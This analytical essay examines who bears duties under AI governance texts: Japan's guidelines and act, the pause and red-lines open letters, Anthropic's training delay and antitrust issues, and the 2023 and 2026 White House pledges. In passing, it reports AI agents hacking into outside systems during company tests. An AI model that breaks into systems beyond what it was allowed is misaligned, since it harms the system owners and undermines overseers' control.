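Japan, which adheres to the OECD Recommendation and has signed the convention, divides AI actors further. The *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026), from its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, sort businesses into three roles. An "AI business user" is roughly what EU law calls a deployer. An "AI provider" is a business that builds AI into a product or service for others, which is not quite the EU's meaning of the term.

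| Role | What the ministries expect | In the bank example |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Builds and trains models, then maintains and improves them after release | The owner of the model |
| AI provider | Checks the system, builds it into a service and supports the businesses that use it | The software company |
| AI business user | Uses the system as the provider intended, tells the provider when circumstances change, and tries to protect customers from unexpected disadvantages | The bank |

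This helps the customer considerably more. If the bank changed its savings terms and never told the software company, the bank is at fault. If the bank passed on the new terms but the software company connected the chatbot to an old document, the software company should correct it. If the model had the right document and still made up an answer, the developer should fix the problem. But somebody first has to find out which of these happened, and the ministries' general advice is that the three should co-operate.

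Under the ministries' guidelines, one business can hold several roles, so a bank that trains its own model is both a developer and a business user. The guidelines don't cover companies that only supply data. Whoever develops, provides or uses the AI is responsible for the data it holds, so a developer can't blame a bad answer on the firm that sold it the training data. The guidelines also don't cover people who use AI outside business, but the ministries warn them that they may suffer some damage if they don't follow the instructions they receive.

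The guidelines are not binding. The ministries chose this form because legislation lags behind the technology and detailed obligations might hold back innovation. They warn that businesses may lose opportunities if society considers their efforts inadequate, which is a prediction about customers rather than a sanction. The Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that Japan began in 2023, allows some outside scrutiny. By March 2026, 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese companies, had submitted reports on how they follow its code of conduct, and the OECD publishes these reports.

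Japan also passed an AI law in May 2025. The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), in its English text, sets out the responsibilities of the national government, local governments, research institutes, businesses and citizens in separate articles. Citizens are to "endeavor to deepen their understanding and interest" in AI. Businesses should try to make active use of AI, and they "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The law firm Hogan Lovells (2025) notes that private entities have no obligations under the act beyond the article on businesses.

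The act defines a "utilization business operator" as anyone who develops or provides products that use AI, or who uses AI in business. The bank, the software company and the developer therefore have the same duty to co-operate, and only the guidelines distinguish between their roles. The act also states that "necessary measures must be implemented" to make the development and use of AI transparent but, like the Asilomar principles, does not assign that duty to anyone. A later article assigns part of this work to the national government by requiring it to issue guidelines, which it did in December 2025.

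The act has no penalties. Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and can then give businesses guidance and advice. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* adds that the government may publish the name of a business that violates its obligations. Article 16 itself mentions only "other necessary measures", so a business can't tell from the act when it would be named. The omission of penalties looks deliberate, since the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development* lists becoming "the friendliest country to develop and utilize AI" as one aim.

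### Making duties depend on role

The argument for the OECD's wording is that the party best placed to act differs from one system to the next. If a developer hosts a chatbot and a bank merely links to it, only the developer can correct its answers. If the bank has instead downloaded an open model and trained it further on its own documents, the original developer can't reach the copy that is giving the wrong advice. A rule that always named the same party would fail in one of these cases.

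Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, makes a related argument about AI systems that take actions inside an organisation, such as changing a bank customer's account. The developer knows most about the model and its dangers, but it doesn't know the bank's contracts, the local rules or who has to approve a change. Wang concludes that the developer should limit what the model can do, while the organisation that deploys it should decide whether a particular action goes ahead. Wang works for a company and favours a control system from Wang's earlier work, so Wang has a stake in this conclusion. Still, the argument shows that it is possible to account for context and give each party a separate job.

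The objection to role-dependent wording is that each party can blame another. The bank can say that the model made the mistake, the developer can say that only the bank knew the terms of the account, and the software company can say that it was waiting for instructions from one of them. All three may be right, and the phrase "according to their respective roles" does not determine which role carries the duty to repair.

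The wording is slightly better than "all stakeholders must", because evidence about who controls what can defeat some excuses. The bank can't claim that it was unable to take a chatbot off its own website. If only one party could have taken a step, it can't blame another for failing to take it. But when several companies build a product together, often two or three of them could have acted, and each can blame the others.

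Drafters could keep most of the flexibility by adding a default:

> The organisation that offers an AI system to the public must correct or withdraw it within one working day of learning of a fault, unless it has published the name of another organisation that has agreed to do so.

The bank could then hand the job to the software company where that made sense, and the customer would always know who was responsible. Governments with different liability laws might have found it hard to agree on such a default, which may be why the OECD's text doesn't have one. The default would also be demanding for a small bank that can't tell a fault in the model from a mistake in its own documents, though the bank could still switch the chatbot off.

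## Public calls to pause or prohibit AI development

Campaigners and researchers have also tried to stop or limit AI development by publishing short texts and collecting signatures. Four drew wide attention between 2023 and 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter, called for a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful models. A one-sentence warning about human extinction followed two months later, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) gives its full text. In September 2025, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) called for an international ban on the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI. A month later, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

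| Text | Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "All AI labs", or governments if there is no quick pause | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Immediately |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody named | Make reducing the risk a "global priority" | None |
| Red-lines call, September 2025 | Governments | Reach an international agreement with enforcement | End of 2026 |
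| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Nobody named | Prohibit development until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support | None |

### The wording of the four calls

The pause letter, published eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, makes the most detailed request. The signatories wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", but, as Fortune (2023) pointed out, they didn't explain how anyone would verify it. They also didn't define "more powerful" than GPT-4, and OpenAI had not published the model's size, so other labs had no clear limit to follow.

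The 2023 open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if labs could not arrange a pause quickly. It didn't specify which governments should act or how long they should wait for the labs. A lab could therefore wait for its rivals to pause, and a government could wait for the labs.

The signatories used two earlier sets of principles as support. The Asilomar Principles call for planning for advanced AI but don't assign it to anyone, and the signatories complained that this planning was "not happening". In a footnote, they cited the OECD's non-binding principles as "legal precedent".

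By 5 May 2023 the letter had 27,565 signatures. Elon Musk signed this letter too, and he founded xAI the same year. The labs did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium. Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* records that AI companies kept accelerating and invested vast sums in infrastructure.

The extinction statement reads, in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", but it doesn't name who should do the mitigating. The rest of the sentence compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, where governments take the lead, which might suggest that they should do so here too. But the signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who could reduce the risk themselves by changing how their companies train models. Because the statement names no responsible party, nobody can report on whether that party complied.

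It may be unfair to hold a single sentence to this standard. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the statement was meant to make severe risks easier to talk about and "open up discussion". Neither Altman nor Hassabis had signed the pause letter, which would have required their companies to stop. Not naming who must act probably won the statement some of its most useful signatures, just as it had helped the Asilomar drafters agree.

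The Center for AI Safety described the signatories of the superintelligence statement as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, with five Nobel laureates and major figures from both left and right. The statement calls for a "prohibition" but does not name who would impose it or who must obey it. Presumably legislatures would impose it on developers, but a ban in one country would not stop development in another. It is also unclear who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or that public support was strong enough to lift the ban. A legislator who wanted to act on the statement would have to write nearly all of the law.

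The red-lines call is much clearer about who must act and by when. It calls on governments to agree, within about 15 months, on limits that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Two of its signatories were Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. Company staff can sign a request to governments more easily than one to their own employers. The organisers gave examples of possible limits, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but endorsed none of them and left the choice to scientists and diplomats.

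### Why "all labs" is a difficult addressee

A call for "all AI labs" to pause can mean that each lab should stop its own training, or that the labs should together bring about an industry-wide pause. The phrase "all key actors" suggests the second meaning. No lab can bring that about alone, since OpenAI, for instance, cannot cancel Google's training runs.

Even if each lab only has to stop its own training, the effect of stopping depends on what other labs do. A lab that stops keeps its own next model from doing harm, but the danger that worried the signatories comes from whichever lab trains the most powerful system. If only the most careful lab stops, a less careful one may take the lead.

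The labs also have no way to decide as a group. A trade union can call a strike because its members have agreed in advance who votes and what result binds them. "All AI labs" has no membership list, chair or vote. Somebody would have to settle which companies count, which training runs are too large, and when the pause ends, and nobody has the authority to do so. (Philosophers disagree on whether such an unorganised group can have duties at all.)

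The closest the companies have come to a joint decision was on 12 September 2026. That morning Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay asking the industry to slow down. By night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which supplies much of the industry's computing hardware, had dissented two days earlier. Amodei's essay proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The executives agreed that there should be limits but did not settle on specific ones, so there was little yet to carry out.

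A lab that stops alone can also fall behind its rivals. If a lab three months ahead of its nearest rival pauses for six months, and the rival keeps working at the same speed, the lab will restart three months behind. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asking the government to support a global effort. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have affected labs unevenly, because any lab whose models were weaker than GPT-4 could have kept training until it caught up with OpenAI.

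Labs ignored the letter partly because of competition and partly because of disagreement over its timing. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down had "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. By 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A lab that disagreed with the letter's timing had no reason to look for a way around the coordination problem.

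### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, when it learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

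This was a real step by a named company, with a date that outsiders could check against later events. But it only postponed one training run while research continued, which was much less than the 2023 signatories had asked for. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

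The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model to estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect, but even twice the estimate would be less than a week.

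Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. This could matter more than the six-week delay because it would apply to each successive model. Lifland's group estimates that continuing the practice throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

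Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, initially 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's, since they used the same group's model. All of these forecasts are highly uncertain, but in each of them Anthropic's voluntary steps gain weeks at most, far less than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

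It is unclear whether Anthropic lost ground. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, although one morning's price is weak evidence about a race that will last for years.

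Outsiders also can't easily tell what Anthropic would have done without the pause. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later training stages anyway, which the announcement doesn't make clear. Evaluators working inside the company might be able to find out, and Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. This partly addresses the verification problem that the 2023 letter left open, but only for one company.

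Olle Häggström, a mathematician who signed the 2023 letter, had compared Amodei's plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 km/h when the driver should stop. After the second essay, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) raised the slower speed to 85 km/h. Lifland views the steps more favorably but also wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. Lifland accepts that one side may not be able to stop for long by itself, and would have the United States resume development, as slowly as it could without losing to China, if the talks failed.

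Amodei's proposals for legislation would require every frontier company to assess the risks each time it starts training a new model, and to observe a waiting period. Each company could comply without its rivals' consent, and a rival subject to the same law would gain nothing by refusing. Foreign competitors would face no such requirements unless their own governments imposed them.

### The antitrust obstacle

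Without a law requiring a slowdown, companies that want to slow down together also face antitrust risk. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, which could include an agreement to improve products more slowly. A company may slow down on its own, but a joint pause, which would protect it from losing ground to competitors, is legally riskier.

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies reached an illegal agreement largely through their executives' public exchange on 12 September, and that a slowdown would give subscribers less for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made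 illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite the employees' July statement as an earlier sign of coordination.

The plaintiffs object to what they call "collective restraint", not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They have to show that the companies made an agreement, not just that company leaders publicly expressed similar opinions. If the plaintiffs are right, the labs could lawfully respond to the 2023 letter individually or under government orders, but not by agreement with each other.

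Amodei had anticipated the difficulty in the September essay, where he asked the US government to help companies talk to each other, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The two positions are partly compatible. Without a waiver, OpenAI can test its own models more thoroughly, but it can't safely promise Google that it will train fewer of them.

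The request met opposition. Republican Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration later called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. But the idea had some support in Congress. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption at one stage of negotiations over the annual defence bill.

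Critics outside government were also suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed other ways to structure safety talks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's point that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has more to gain than its rivals if everyone slows down and keeps their places.

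In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether safety cooperation between AI companies needed special protection. Most of the answers in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many experts would welcome guidance from the authorities. One option is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Several experts thought courts could handle genuine safety cooperation under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

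One expert objected to weighing lost competition against safety at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned competitive bidding among engineers, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected public safety as a justification for suppressing competition. The ruling is a problem for AI companies, whose argument for slowing down is that competition makes them less safe.

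Evan Miller, a lawyer who advises on antitrust, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already legally do more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Sharing a method for testing models is probably easier to defend under antitrust law than agreeing on when to train them, which is what the 2023 letter asked for. The letter's fallback, a government moratorium, would be legally simpler, because a company that obeys a statute isn't making a deal with its competitors.

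### Governments and the 2026 deadline

Governments have shown they can stop a particular company. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's, according to Parekh. These actions limited the use of finished models, not training, and applied only to those two companies. An international agreement is harder because governments have to act together, though they have established ways to negotiate and sign treaties.

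In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the red-lines deadline, countries had not reached the kind of international agreement the signatories had requested. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Even if countries meet his timetable, they could miss the red-lines deadline by up to eleven months.

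The Secretary-General's appeal binds nobody, since a Secretary-General can't impose duties on states. A framework adopted as a treaty could bind the states that accepted it, but it would normally bind Anthropic or OpenAI only through national law. A state that stayed out would have no new duty, and neither would developers there.

A week later, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Declarations by the G20, a group of major economies, are political commitments, so a compact in that form would commit the governments that endorsed it but would not legally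 bind them or any company.

Burnham could ask Parliament to impose duties on developers in Britain without waiting for other countries. But he has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). "Humans must keep control" also does not specify which systems or, like Asilomar's principle, which humans.

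The red-lines call sets a deadline, so outsiders will know that governments have missed it if there is no agreement on 31 December. They will find it much harder to tell which government is at fault, because each can claim that it was ready to sign and the others weren't. The signatories could also have asked each government to ban the worst uses of AI in its own country by the same date. That would have been weaker than a treaty, but no government could have blamed another for its own failure to act.

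## The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026

In July 2023, four months after the Future of Life Institute called on "all AI labs" to pause, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight public, voluntary commitments to the White House in their own names. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth company in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

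Each company promised only what it would do itself. Anthropic could test its own models regardless of what Google did, so neither had to organise the industry first, and outsiders knew which company to complain to. It was much less clear how much each company had promised.

### The wording of the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, describe the eight commitments in detail.

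| Subject | What the companies promised |
|---|---|
| Testing | To have insiders and outsiders attack their models on purpose, looking for dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking |
| Information sharing | To tell governments and other companies about risks |
| Model weights | To protect unreleased weights from hackers and dishonest staff |
| Outside reports | To reward people who find and report flaws |
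| AI-made content | To develop watermarks or similar marks for audio and images |
| Public reporting | To publish what their models can do, their limits and the results of safety evaluations |
| Risks to society | To support research on harms such as bias, and to protect privacy and children |
| Society's problems | To support AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer |

The July 2023 commitments covered only generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples given of that frontier. A company could release a model exactly as capable as GPT-4 untested without breaking its commitments. For the September announcement, the White House changed the threshold to the company's own most advanced model. A smaller company's next flagship would then be covered even if it was much less capable than GPT-4, but a cheap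 version of an older model still would not be.

Some of the verbs describe acts that an outsider can check, such as to "establish bounties, contests, or prizes" for reporting flaws. Others are much vaguer. The sentence "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" leaves a company room to do little, because "generally" allows exceptions and a new job title might count as empowerment. The companies also promised to work with industry peers and standards bodies "as appropriate" towards a way of identifying AI-made content, so a company that attended one meeting a year could argue that more would not have been appropriate.

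The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House called them "an important bridge to government action". Biden then issued an executive order on AI, which Trump later rescinded, but nobody cancelled the 2023 commitments, so in principle they still apply to the companies.

The commitments were weakest on who would check that the companies kept them. In their report on the July announcement, O'Brien and Miller noted that some of the promises call for outside oversight but do not specify who will audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

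### How the companies scored

Wang and colleagues did some of that checking. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each a verbatim excerpt, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched for documents that the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024. A company earned a point when these documents, rather than leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the excerpt describes.

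The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, or about four indicators, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed earlier tended to do better. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60 per cent, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon.

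Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. A zero doesn't prove that a company's weights were easy to steal, because the company may have good reasons not to publish details of its security, and public reporting was the only commitment under which the companies had promised to publish anything. Some signatories also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect. Wang and colleagues recommend giving different promises to companies with different roles, which is similar to Japan's approach of separating developers from providers.

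The scores could also be too generous, because a company earns a point for advancing AI safety research even if it would have done so without the pledge. The 53 per cent is therefore best read as the share of their promises that the companies had publicly shown they were keeping. That figure is still useful, because a hospital choosing a chatbot can rely only on what it can see.

Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on the design of the commitments, since nobody created a way to monitor them. When it announced them, the White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities" and take unspecified "decisive action". A simple improvement would be for each company to report publicly, six months after signing, what it had done about each commitment and whether it had changed anything as a result.

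### The accord of 29 September 2026

The Trump administration obtained its own named promises in September 2026, after several companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, is under 400 words long, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

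The companies had a large part in drafting it. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposed the idea and circulated a draft before a White House lunch on 29 September. Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support among the guests.

Six executives signed alongside Trump: Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed, though both had in 2023. Only five of the 16 companies that made the 2023 commitments joined the new accord, and xAI was the only new signatory.

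Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes part of the main statement of responsibility: "we believe every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". This improves on "AI systems should be safe" because it makes each company responsible for its own models, so Google is responsible for Google's and Meta for Meta's.

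The sentence is still imprecise. "We believe" introduces an opinion, and "responsible" could refer to precautions or to liability. "Every company" includes Microsoft and Amazon, which did not agree to the sentence. "Its own technology" is unclear when several companies build a product together. In the case of the bank's chatbot, the developer could vouch for its model and the software company for its code, but the customer lost money because of how the two were connected.

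The signatories then committed to four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models.

**Internal controls.** Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas "like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". They should also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The word "unintended" makes the second requirement hard to apply. If engineers tell an agent to break into a practice network and it breaks into a real one, the company can say it never intended the result, but that would admit a breach. A company that gave its agent very broad instructions could argue that they covered nearly anything the agent did.

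Under the 2026 pledge, each company should "empower an internal team" to ensure that the controls work and "that any issues are remediated". "Empower" was also one of the soft verbs in the 2023 pledge, and the passive "are remediated" leaves open who must make the repairs. The team's standing inside the company matters a good deal. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

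**An external auditor or evaluator** should assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. Suppose it checks each model for chemical dangers by asking it 20 easy questions. An honest auditor could confirm that staff asked every model all 20 questions, as intended, without judging whether the questions were any good.

An independent committee of the company's directors should receive reports from the other teams and the auditor, and ensure that someone fixes the problems. The internal team can then go to the committee if the chief executive ignores it. But directors answer mainly to shareholders, and none of the accord's four layers includes publishing a report. On this point the accord is weaker than the 2023 commitments, in which companies promised to publish their safety evaluations.

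The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The accord names actors and actions but lacks what the institutional grammar calls an "or else", because it sets no penalty and names nobody to impose one. French lawyer Eric Barbry, quoted by New Vision, asked, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply with these principles?" The accord also had no deadlines at first, so a company that had done nothing by November could truthfully say it was still working on its commitments.

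### The deadlines of 3 December

The dates came two months later, at a meeting between the six companies and the administration's AI task force. The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, had adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), is one of its vice chairs.

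Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company has now committed to do. (The list has SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, where the September reports had xAI.)

| Deadline | Commitment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor will examine, and by when |
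| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How far ahead the timeline may run |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | How demanding the standards must be |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to hold a meeting" at which independent directors check whether the company is complying | What happens if the committee does not meet |

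On 1 January anyone can look for each company's roadmap, and a missing roadmap will be evidence that the company missed its deadline. It is harder to check whether a company has hired an auditor, because it has promised to hire one but not to announce the hire.

There is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could sign a contract on December 31, receive the audit two years later and still meet every deadline in the table. By then it might have replaced the audited models several times. The order of the dates is also awkward, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may have little to audit against. The board committees should meet by the day the standards are due, and their first review of compliance may have to proceed without an audit.

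These problems can be fixed, and five dated tasks are much better than none. A deadline for the finished audit, with a published summary, would probably improve them most. The task force has not said what it will do if a company is late, and the pledges remain voluntary.

### Is "morally binding" enough?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote on the day the accord appeared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump justified this preference by saying frontier models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to "get into" them.

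This view has some merit. The people who train a model usually know far more about it than an inspector does, and six companies accepted specific tasks within weeks of the events that prompted them. Congress had achieved nothing comparable. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus on legislation had been "elusive" and that the technology had made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete.

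But Sacks's phrase is accurate only for forward-looking responsibility, because the companies accepted tasks but not liability, and the accord contains no way to hold them liable for breaking it. Trump's argument about complexity also doesn't explain why the accord has no penalty, since checking whether a company has hired an auditor requires no knowledge of neural networks.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, though constitutions usually provide for a court that can rule on a breach. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, as saying that self-regulation by big technology companies has been "a proven failure". She wants Congress to act. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation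 and a change in the competition between developers can reduce the harm. Musk, who signed the accord, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

Khan's verdict is a little strong for the evidence on AI. The 2023 scores are mixed, and they can't show what the companies would have done without a pledge. Barbry has doubts about punishment, but he thinks companies cannot simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation are growing. A company that missed the December deadline would give legislators an easy argument for a statute. But that pressure depends on somebody noticing, and it would fade if the public lost interest in AI safety.

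Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start. They may have had different next steps in mind, since Amodei has asked for legislation.

### When a broken pledge becomes a false statement

A promise that names a responsible company can have a legal consequence that its drafters did not write into it. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It does not require a company to hire a safety auditor, but a company that falsely tells its customers it has hired one may be breaking the law.

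Suppose a company announces in January that an independent auditor has tested its safety controls. In fact it has signed a contract, and the auditor hasn't started. A woman who is choosing between two chatbots reads the announcement and pays for that company's product. Under the FTC's long-standing policy on deception, which dates from 1983, the commission would have to show three things:

- The company made a claim, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead.
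- A customer acting reasonably could have taken the claim the wrong way.
- The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what customers bought or did.

The commission would not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that the chatbot had harmed her. A first violation usually leads to an order to stop, with fines if the company later breaks the order.

A broken promise is harder to build a case on than a false report. A company that promises to hire an auditor by 31 December and misses the date can reply that it sincerely planned to hire one. The case is stronger if the promise is still on the company's website in March, when customers would reasonably take it as a description of what the company does. Internal emails showing that nobody had ever looked for an auditor would also help.

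The wording also matters. "We have hired an external auditor" is either true or false, but it would be very difficult to prove that a company had not "generally" empowered its safety team, or that its executives do not believe every company is responsible for its own technology. A statement like "AI systems should be safe", which is typical of the Asilomar Principles, could not mislead a customer about any company's conduct because it doesn't describe any company's conduct. Signing such a principle might imply something about the signatory, but it's hard to see what fact the signature would misrepresent.

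The FTC has enforced voluntary promises about data privacy. Companies could choose whether to join Privacy Shield, a former arrangement for transferring personal data from Europe to the United States, and the commission brought cases against those that falsely claimed to participate. No regulator is known to have brought a similar case over a broken AI safety pledge, so it is unclear how a court would treat one.

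The closest development is an FTC investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) describes a sweeping inquiry into the two companies' safety practices that began days after Trump praised the industry for policing itself. The inquiry could in theory cover statements about safety, but it is not known to rest on a broken pledge. In July 2026 the commission also proposed a policy on a different kind of deception, under which companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws could be deceiving consumers, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

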